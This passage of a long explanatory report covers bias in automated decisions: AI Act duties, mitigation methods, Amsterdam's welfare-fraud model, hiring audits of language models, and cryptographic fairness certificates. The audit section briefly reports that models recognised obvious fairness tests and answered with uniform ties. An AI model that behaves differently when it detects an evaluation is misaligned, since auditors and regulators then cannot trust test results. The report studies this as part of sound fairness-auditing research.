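Two clauses of the AI Act require more than publication. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take particular care where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a lender trains its next model only on people the current one approved. Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

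The lender's last answer, "Nothing so far", would be acceptable under a law that requires only publication, but it could be an admission of a breach under Article 10(2)(g). The lender might still argue that the gap in selection rates reflects a real difference in repayment, though ignoring the missing outcomes and the shortage of records from group B would be harder to defend.

This duty also has weaknesses. The Act doesn't define "appropriate", and providers of credit and hiring systems generally assess their own compliance before selling the systems. Authorities can demand the technical file, but a refused applicant has no general right to see it. Organisations that use a system receive instructions that should, where appropriate, include its performance for particular groups. New York's law doesn't require employers to improve the figures it makes them disclose to outsiders. The European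 rules will require improvement once they apply in December 2027, but few outsiders will be able to see the figures.

### Checking a claimed correction

The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't check a correction without it. Suppose the lender announces that it has raised its selection rate for group B from 50% to 60%. It may have improved its model, or it may have discouraged 333 people whom it would have refused anyway from applying, so that its 1,000 approvals now come from 1,667 applicants. In the second case, nobody in group B would have gained a loan. An outsider could tell which had happened only if the lender published the number of applicants before and after the change.

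The Home Office's description of its replacement software shows why such details matter. In December 2025 the department wrote in its summary that the software "can be used at settings" with no significant variation between groups, and a spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it had "no statistically significant bias". By November 2026 the department was describing it as "without bias", which is a much stronger claim. A test with few people can easily miss a real difference, and software that treats groups alike at one threshold may not do so at another. When Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold the police were using with the old software, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say. Even a full set of test results for the new software would not show how it treats the people whose photographs the police search unless the threshold in use were also disclosed.

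## Mitigating bias after it is found

A lender that finds a bias can correct it by changing its data, its model's training or its decisions. These corrections require data on people's group membership at different stages, and that often determines which ones the lender may legally use.

### Three places to intervene

The best-known way to change the data is reweighing, which makes some training records count for more than others. Each record gets the weight

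w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

This is the number of such records one would expect if repayment were unrelated to group, divided by the actual number. Suppose the invented lender somehow knew the outcomes of all 10,000 applicants, 70% of whom would repay:

| | Actual number | Expected if unrelated to group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 6,000 | 5,600 | 0.93 |
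| Group A, would not repay | 2,000 | 2,400 | 1.20 |
| Group B, would repay | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.40 |
| Group B, would not repay | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |

In the weighted data, 70% of each group repays. Suppose the lender retrains its model on these data, and the model can distinguish the groups through proxies. Retraining then changes every score but no decisions. For example, the 100 people in group B who used to score 55% now score 74%, because the 55 who would repay count as 77 and the other 45 count as 27. The lender still refuses all of them because its threshold is 75%.

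Reweighing makes most sense when the old records are unfair, for example because managers hired qualified women less often than qualified men. Here the records are correct, so the new scores overstate how often people in group B repay.

To change the training, the lender adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises:

wrong decisions + λ × gap in selection rates (in percentage points).

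The number λ (lambda), which somebody has to choose, is how many more wrong decisions the lender would accept to narrow the gap by one point. The lender's current model makes 1,400 wrong decisions with a gap of 25 points. The model that also used rent records made 1,400 with a gap of 18.75 points, so any λ above zero would favour it over the current model. A third model that made 1,500 wrong decisions with a gap of 10 points would be preferred to both only if λ were above about 11.

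The third option is to leave the model unchanged and change the decisions, as Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) describes two versions of their method. If the system produces scores, the lender can set a separate threshold for each group. With a threshold of 50% for group B and 75% for group A, the lender would make 100 more loans to group B, of which 55 would be repaid. Group B's selection rate would rise to 55%.

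If the system outputs only yes or no, the lender can reverse some of its decisions at random. To give group B the same true and false positive rates as group A, the lender would refuse 25 of the 1,000 people in group B whom the system now approves and approve 225 of the 1,000 it now refuses. On average, this would add 200 bad loans and leave the number of good loans unchanged.

### When the lender must know the group

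Reweighing and training penalties require group membership only in the training records. Separate thresholds and random reversals require every new applicant's group, and they can give two people with the same score different decisions because they belong to different groups.

Changing a decision because of a person's protected trait is often illegal, even when it favours a disadvantaged group. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) notes that Britain's Equality Act forbids this except in special cases. For example, the Act lets organisations treat disabled people more favourably. In the United States, Title VII has since 1991 expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently on those grounds. In the EU, Article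 4a of the AI Act requires a lender to delete data on ethnicity after correcting a bias, which it could hardly do if it needed the data for every decision.

Corrections made during training are easier to defend, but the Office of Legal Counsel's objection to deliberately changing a racial balance could also apply to a penalty that an American employer adds during training to reduce bias.

### Which method works best

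*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods on 8 tasks, using 11 measures of performance and 4 of fairness. The best method beat the others in only 30% of the scenarios. An earlier comparison by Friedler and colleagues, cited in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), found that results also depended on how researchers divided the data between training and testing.

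Cruz and Hardt (2023) reached a much firmer conclusion in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They found that taking the most accurate set of scores and choosing thresholds for each group was at least as accurate as every other method, whatever size of gap was allowed between the groups' true and false positive rates. They trained 11,000 models in 11 tests on six datasets, most of them from US census surveys of up to 2.3 million records.

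Earlier studies had missed this for two reasons. They often required threshold adjustment to achieve exact equality but allowed newer methods to leave a small gap, which is easier. They also compared methods built on different models, so a method could score better because its underlying model was better. Cruz and Hardt corrected for the second problem by "unprocessing" each fair model, which meant choosing the thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness, and then compared the results. They also found that one popular training method took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

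The newer methods had some value, because in three of the five census datasets a model trained with one of them produced the most accurate underlying scores. The finding covers only tabular data (not images or text), one kind of fairness, and methods with usable software. It is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, since a method can be the best at closing one gap and still do worse than others on other measures.

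*Where to Intervene?* (2026) supports the finding in a harder setting. Its models were trained on synthetic records, which imitate real ones, with noise added so that nobody can trace an individual. Adjusting decisions gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than adjusting data in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, though the average advantage was small.

The method with the best evidence requires the lender to know each applicant's group, so it is also the method the law most often forbids.

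### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. The invented lender could equalise its selection rates at 50% by refusing 2,000 people in group A whom it now approves. Even if it refused those with the lowest scores, 1,700 of them would have repaid. The impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 1, but no more people in group B would get loans.

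Taking something from the better-off group can sometimes help the other group. If the lender had money for only 7,000 loans, refusing people in group A would free loans for group B, and the lender would have to decide who had the better claim to them. The case against levelling down is strongest when, as here, one group's loss does not benefit the other.

The random reversals in group B also level down. The lender's decisions about that group were more accurate, and the correction deliberately makes them worse without helping anybody in group A. Cruz and Hardt note that requiring exactly equal error rates can keep every group but one below the accuracy it could have had, and that allowing a small gap can make the randomising unnecessary. The size of the gap alone does not show these losses, so the lender should publish each group's figures before and after the correction.

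When a decision burdens people instead of benefiting them, levelling down means burdening more people. A city that wrongly investigates migrants more often than other residents could close the gap by wrongly investigating more of the other residents.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Waller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether anyone was using these correction methods in practice. Amsterdam used one that year on people applying for welfare. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

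The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, gave each welfare application a risk score and sent those above 0.56 for investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

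The city took nearly every precaution that experts recommend. People could inspect how the model reached its results. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would decide. The city assessed the effects on human rights and privacy, and the consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project.

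The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to drop some inputs, including age, and the city agreed. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city defined fairness as an equal share of each group being wrongly flagged, counting everybody in the group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depended on that choice. These are its figures for the first model:

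| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. The disparity is reversed in the last row, so a defender of the model could have claimed it was biased against the Dutch.

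The city also tested the model on about eleven months of real applications, which experts reinvestigated without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers too, which is unusual, and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

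To correct the model, the city reweighted its 3,400 training records, which came from past investigations. It gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation if the person had a non-Western nationality, and more if the nationality was Western. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the nationalities almost vanished, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. However, the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as expected from the conflict between fairness criteria. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

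Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the correction might help migrants overall while leaving migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. The city went ahead, and its elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July 2023 according to the register. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the people who should be flagged.

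Lighthouse Reports can explain part of this failure. More than half of the training records were cases that deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new bias. Some of that bias may have been due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, 22% more would be about 98 women, and chance could easily produce a difference of 18. The same uncertainty prevented the city from clearing the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating".

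In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the caseworkers did on almost all sensitive traits.

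De Koning and some colleagues wanted another year to improve the model. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, now thinks it may be too early to use AI for this purpose. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city also made a decision when it returned to the caseworkers, whom its own tests had found biased. His objection is fair, because the city cancelled the model for failing a test that its existing procedure had also failed.

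The critics don't think a better model would have solved the problem. De Zwart thinks it is wrong to judge people by data about what others did in the past, and asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling threatens the presumption of innocence and the right to social security, and that secrecy leaves people powerless to challenge it. Amsterdam was far more open than most governments, but that addresses only the complaint about secrecy.

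### Telling a language model to be fair

A company that uses a general-purpose language model to screen job applicants usually can't reweight the model's training data. The simplest correction is an instruction, such as a reminder that race and gender must not influence the decision. This works well in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that it often fails when the request looks more like real hiring.

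Researchers gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. With little other information, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. These gaps all favoured black candidates over white candidates, and gender gaps favoured women. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

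Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. In one test, researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and found neither mentioned in its reasoning.

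Karvonen and Marks don't establish exactly why the instructions fail. A plausible reason is that an instruction leaves the information about race in the model and relies on the model to ignore it in every possible setting. Their alternative was to edit that information. As a model reads a CV, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The edit has three steps:

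1. Average the activations for texts about black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a "direction" for race.
2. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, the midpoint is 1.
3. Whenever the model reads or writes, set its activations along that direction to the midpoint, and leave everything else alone.

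The same edit is applied to gender. It usually reduced gaps to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, a case where deleting names would not have removed the bias. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

The researchers tested only black and white candidates and only men and women, and left out disability and age. To make the edit, an employer also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models generally don't give. The edit must also be tailored to each model, because *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race was spread across many internal units and that no single map of those units worked for every model.

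### Audits from 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than American employers had in a large field experiment. No later model significantly favoured white-sounding names. Most favoured black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and a few, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

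The change probably comes from the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and social norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after that stage. The training made the advantages of women and black candidates about five times as large, and a penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Across 20 finished models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, black candidates 8% more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less likely than others.

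Human employers do worse on two of these measures, giving 32% fewer positive responses to black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled applicants. But the models' treatment of disabled people suggests that developers corrected the biases they were thinking about. In the one model family whose training data are fully public, safety examples advocating equality for disabled people were 40% less common than those advocating it for racial groups.

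The most recent of these audits found much less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first among four candidates helped a candidate at least as much as any name did.

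This is encouraging, but it is not enough to justify using the models. The test signalled race and gender only through names, whereas Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's traits outright. The prompts were also minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found that bias returned when they added realistic details. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit harmed them. One fixed correction could therefore increase bias for some adverts.

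Models also recognise obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked about the purpose they usually identified a test of fairness or bias. The models did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. But a supplier can't learn much from a test that always ends in a tie.

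A model can also make equal decisions while representing groups differently internally. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a model that made equal mortgage decisions for applicants with different racially associated names. Its activations still differed by race, and shifting them towards those for one group changed the decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that ordinary tests missed differences in how models represented people's abilities. Such a difference doesn't wrong anyone by itself, but it could affect decisions when the prompt changes, so it is a reason to test more widely.

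### Who accepts what remains

Suppose the invented lender adopts the lower threshold for group B, and the law allows it. Its impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.73, still below four-fifths. It refuses 45 creditworthy people in group B instead of 100, and still refuses 600 in group A. Another 45 people in group B take loans that they will not repay, so someone has to decide whether the overall result is acceptable.

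Under the UAE guidelines, the organisation itself judges any remaining bias. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. In both cases, the people making the judgement benefit from a favourable one.

Amsterdam did better in one respect, because a politician accountable to the city council made the final decision. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of that council, thinks questions such as "What is bias?" should have gone to elected representatives before the city spent years on the model. The people whom the model would score could only advise, and the city overrode their advice. Letting them appeal decisions may not win them over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly.

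Nobody has formally accepted the caseworkers' bias either. Amsterdam promised a report on it, and by June 2025 had postponed the date several times.

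## Proofs about the program

A proof needs an exact statement. "The lender's software is fair" is too vague to prove or refute, but "version 3 of the model gives the same decision to any two applicants whose files differ only in the group field" is exact enough. A proof also needs stated assumptions, such as that the lender uses version 3. A certificate consists of an exact statement, its proof and its assumptions. Some certificates concern only the program, so a lender can obtain them without knowing anything about the people who will apply.

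### One rule for everyone

Online casinos already advertise games as "provably fair". They mean something narrow, which is that the casino didn't change the result after seeing the bet. A housing lottery can work the same way. Suppose a city has one flat to let and ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9:

1. The city secretly picks a digit, say 7, and publishes a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope.
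2. Each applicant submits a digit. Suppose the ten digits add up to 26.
3. The city opens the envelope. The total is 33, which ends in 3, so applicant 3 gets the flat.

To make the commitment, the city attaches a long random string to the 7 and runs both through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the 7, and the city can't find a different digit and string that produce the same code. Once the city reveals the digit and the string, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. Without the random string, an applicant could compute the codes for all ten digits and see which one matched.

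The city could still cheat by telling a friend its digit. A friend who enters last and can see the other nine digits can choose a digit that makes him win, so the applicants should also commit to their digits before anyone reveals one. The city could also refuse to open its envelope when it dislikes the result. Everyone would know that it had misbehaved, and an authority could then assume the worst.

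*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes redesigning the US State Department's visa lottery with methods like these. It points out that publishing the lottery's source code would not have been enough, because a program that draws random numbers gives a different result each time it runs. An outsider can't tell whether the official winner came from the first run or the fiftieth.

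Their broader aim, which they call procedural regularity, is for an organisation to announce a set of rules and apply them consistently in every case. The lender could commit to its model before it accepts any applications, then commit to each applicant's file and each decision. If somebody complains, a court can order the lender to reveal the committed model, file and decision, and to run the model again.

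A zero-knowledge proof lets a lender show that its model produced a decision from an applicant's file without revealing the model or the file. The usual illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind man who believes they are identical. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A woman with normal sight tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Cryptographers have found ways to do the same for calculations, so an applicant can check that the lender's model produced her decision without learning how the model works.

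These proofs show only that the lender applied its rule consistently, and a harsh rule can be applied consistently. If the lender's secret rule were to refuse everyone in group B, the lender could still commit to that rule, apply it to all 2,000 people, and prove to each that it had used the same rule for every applicant. Similarly, a casino game can be "provably fair" even if it pays back only 90 cents of each dollar that players stake. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy.

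Proving consistency is still worthwhile because it stops a manager from making an exception for a relative, and stops the lender from replacing a discriminatory rule with a neutral one after someone sues. But the proof doesn't show that the applicant's file is correct. If a clerk types an income of $40,000 instead of $45,000, the lender can still prove that it applied its rule properly. The proof also doesn't cover a loan officer who overrules the software, and the lender needs a new commitment each time it retrains the model.

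### Checking every possible applicant

The lender might also want to prove that its model treats like cases alike. In the simplest version, no two files that differ only in the protected trait may get different decisions. If f is the model and x is everything in the file except the group, then for every possible x

f(x, A) = f(x, B).

This is a narrow form of individual fairness, in which two people count as similar only if everything else about them is the same.

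Testing can't establish this for every possible file. If a file has ten inputs with 100 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years. A verifier is a program that checks whole regions of files at once, by calculating the lowest and highest scores that any file in the region could get. Suppose another lender, with incomes and debts in thousands of dollars, uses the formula

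score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debts + 2 if the applicant is in group A,

and approves everyone who scores at least 75. The verifier could begin with these regions:

| Income | Debts | Lowest score | Highest score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 80 | 0 to 10 | 77 | 92 | Everyone gets a loan, so group makes no difference |
| 60 to 70 | 0 to 5 | 76 | 87 | Everyone gets a loan, so group makes no difference |
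| 60 to 70 | 5 to 10 | 72 | 83 | Undecided |

The verifier then splits the undecided region into smaller ones until it finds a person with an income of $61,000 and debts of $7,500, who would score 76.5 in group A and 74.5 in group B. This counterexample disproves the claim that the formula treats like cases alike.

A neural network is harder to check. It consists of layers of units, each of which adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest possible values one layer at a time, and the range tends to become too wide. In an example from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), two units can each reach 14, but never for the same applicant. A simple verifier does not account for this and calculates that the output lies between −1.8 and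 1, when the true minimum is −0.6. It therefore could not prove that the output stays above −1, even though it does. Because the calculated range is never too narrow, a region that passes is fair in this sense, but a region that doesn't pass may be fair too.

Ordinary networks do badly on these checks. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, report that a verifier called Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 commonly used classifiers and reached no conclusion about the other six.

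### Training with a built-in certificate

Zhang and Sun try to avoid this problem by starting from a network that is already fair and keeping it fair during training. The starting network has weights close to zero, so it hardly distinguishes between people. This makes it almost useless for predictions but easy to verify. Fairify proved the starting networks fair on all six datasets, in 2 to 38 minutes each. During training, the program randomly replaces the protected trait in some records, at a rate that should cancel the trait's average effect on the weights.

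The datasets ranged from 1,000 German credit records to 218,415 health records. The main network had five hidden layers with 124 units in total. After training, the researchers changed the protected trait in each test record and counted how often the decision stayed the same:

| Dataset and trait | Same decision, ordinary training | Same decision, new method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
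|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 96.4% | 100% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 84.2% | 100% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| German credit, age | 88.5% | 100% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| COMPAS, race | 90.1% | 100% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Health, gender | 64.1% | 100% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law students, gender | 25.6% | 100% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, except on COMPAS. Training on the census data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training. The method also worked on a network with about 8.4 million parameters.

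Zhang and Sun describe the finished networks as formally proven fair, but their central theorem establishes only that a network is "expected" to remain fair after an update. The argument depends on averages over the random replacements and on the updates being small, so the effects may not cancel exactly in an actual training run. They ran Fairify only on the starting networks, so the perfect scores in the table come from tests on particular records. Those scores are good evidence, but a regulator who wanted a proof would ask for the finished network to pass a verifier, which could take a long time. On an ordinary network trained on the census data, Fairify spent nearly three hours on 21 of 16,000 regions and didn't confirm any of them.

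### Repairing a finished model

A bank that buys a model may not be able to retrain it from scratch. Ma and colleagues' method instead repairs a finished network around 100 chosen records. Each record has a neighbourhood of similar people who differ in the protected trait and, in some tests, slightly in one other respect, such as working one more hour a week. The method first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the range of values within each neighbourhood. It then searches for the smallest change to the last layer that provably gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same decision.

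They tested this on networks from earlier verification studies, using census, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing data. All 100 neighbourhoods passed in every test. Repair for one trait at a time took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

The guarantee covers only those neighbourhoods, though the repair also helped outside them. On average, the share of all records for which changing the protected trait alone could change the decision fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. For race in the census data, the share after the repair was higher, at 1.5%, or about 720 of the 48,842 people in the dataset. None of them could tell from the certificate that they were affected.

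A tolerance of one hour that seems reasonable around one person can be absurd as a rule for every possible person. If someone who works 40 hours must get the same decision as someone who works 41, and 41 must get the same as 42, then the chain eventually connects 20 hours with 60, and the model would have to ignore working hours altogether.

### A proof that leaves the gap alone

A much easier way to prove that the group field never changes a decision is to leave it out of the model. If the invented lender's model never receives the field, f(x, A) and f(x, B) are the same calculation, so a one-line proof covers every possible applicant. The lender still approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B. The proof compares two versions of the same file, but the gap arises because people in the two groups have different files. For example, most applicants in group A have high incomes and most in group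 B have low ones. The same proof would work for a lender that approved only people in the north of the city.

The certificate rules out one kind of discrimination, in which the model gives someone a worse decision because of the value in the group field. This is useful to a bank that buys a model with hundreds of inputs and can't easily tell how the model uses them. The certificate doesn't rule out discrimination through proxies.

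*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a short hiring program that never reads an applicant's ethnicity. It uses only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. In the imaginary population, belonging to one ethnic group adds five to the rank of a person's college. An applicant with 13 years of experience from a college ranked 16th gets the job. If she had belonged to that group, her college would have ranked 21st and the program would have rejected her. Changing ethnicity and adjusting college rank to match reversed the decisions for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants.

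A verifier that changed only the ethnicity field would find nothing wrong with this program. Finding the 2,250 cases requires an assumption about how ethnicity affects where people study. The researchers knew the size of that effect because their population was invented. An employer would have to estimate it, and a certificate based on the estimate could be wrong even if the mathematics was correct.

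### Certificates for a secret model

Lenders usually keep their models secret from competitors and applicants who might learn to game them. Several systems therefore combine a fairness test with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so that a lender can prove that its model passes the test without revealing the model.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate along with her decision. The certificate contains a distance, and guarantees that everyone whose other inputs lie within that distance of hers gets the same decision, whatever their protected traits. For every possible value of the protected traits, the system calculates how far her file is from the nearest one that would get a different decision. It then reports a figure slightly below the smallest of these distances, because an exact distance would take much longer to prove.

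The certificate may disappoint a refused applicant, since it proves that the lender would also have refused people very similar to her. A short distance doesn't necessarily indicate unfairness, because anyone just below a lender's threshold is close to people above it, even if the lender has never asked about race or sex.

FairProof also works only for tiny networks. The largest in the experiments had ten hidden units. On German credit data, each certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and occupied 43.5 kilobytes, though the applicant could check it in seconds. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that the time grows exponentially with the number of units.

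Proving something about groups is easier to scale. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a system that can prove that the gap in approval rates is below a public limit. For a lender it would work in three stages:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the gap is small enough on its own test data.
2. Each applicant sends her file to the lender and a commitment to the file to an auditor, so the lender can't alter the file afterwards.
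3. The auditor checks a limited number of past decisions. The lender proves that the committed model made them, and that the gap among actual applicants was also below the limit.

The third stage prevents the lender from showing the auditor one model and using another on its customers. Applicants hardly have to wait, because most of the work happens after they have their decisions.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, save time by proving limits on a model's unfairness from its weights, instead of proving each prediction separately. *ZK-SR117* (2026) applies a zero-knowledge proof to 32,768 real mortgage applications from the United States, and the gap it certifies is within 0.3 percentage points of the true one. The four systems compare as follows:

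| System | What the lender proves | Size of the test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | People near one applicant get the same decision | Up to 10 hidden units | About a minute per applicant on German credit data |
| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | The gap between groups is below a limit | Up to 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per applicant, plus up to 9.7 seconds for the audit |
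| FairZK, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues | The model's unfairness is below a calculated limit | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds per model |
| *ZK-SR117* | The size of the approval gap in a set of applications | 32,768 applications | Under 4 seconds for each batch of 1,024 |

These figures suggest that computing time will not be the main obstacle for an ordinary credit model. Choosing the limit is harder. The invented lender can prove that it complies if the regulator allows a gap of 30 percentage points, but not if the regulator allows only 10. The cryptography works equally well for either limit and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

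### Fresh people for the test

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a certificate tied to an audit dataset the provider already knows may not hold for new people, even when the cryptography is sound. As a remedy, they have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample of people, independent of the model and its training data. The provider then proves in zero knowledge how the committed model performs on that sample. The city in the housing lottery similarly has to seal its digit before it sees anyone else's.

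The sample also has to be large. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that a model is wrong about at most 10% of people. With a sample of 10,000 people, the auditor could accept any model that is wrong about at most 12% of the sample. The chance of rejecting a model that meets the 10% standard would be below one in a thousand, and so would the chance of accepting one whose true error rate is above 14%. Lowering the 14% limit to 12% would take a sample of 40,000 people.

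These numbers would be a serious burden for the invented lender, which has only 10,000 applicants. To count the lender's mistakes, the auditor would also need to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, though checking the gap in approval rates doesn't require this. For either check, the auditor can't safely reuse a sample once the provider has seen the records in it, so a lender that retrained its model every month would need a new sample every month.

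## Statistical guarantees about groups of people

An auditor who tests a model on a random sample can bound the likely sampling error, but can't find out how the model treats everybody. For the invented lender, the guarantee might be that, with 95% confidence, the gap between the groups' true positive rates is below 5 percentage points for people drawn in the same way as the test sample.

The 95% means that if many auditors drew separate samples and used the same method, at most about one in twenty would report a limit smaller than the true gap. It doesn't mean that the lender treats 95% of applicants fairly. The guarantee covers only the criterion it names, so the same lender could still have a 25-point gap in selection rates. It also assumes that future applicants are drawn like the test sample, which the sample alone can't confirm.

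### How many people a guarantee needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a sufficient sample size without assuming anything about the model. Suppose a group's true rate is p, and an auditor measures a rate of p̂ among n people drawn at random. The chance that the two differ by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²).

The 5-point guarantee then takes three steps:

1. If the auditor measures each group's rate to within 2.5 points, the measured gap is within 5 points of the true one. So t is 0.025.
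2. The auditor may be wrong 5% of the time, which leaves a 2.5% risk for each group.
3. Setting 2e^(−2n × 0.025²) equal to 0.025 gives n = ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²), or 3,506.

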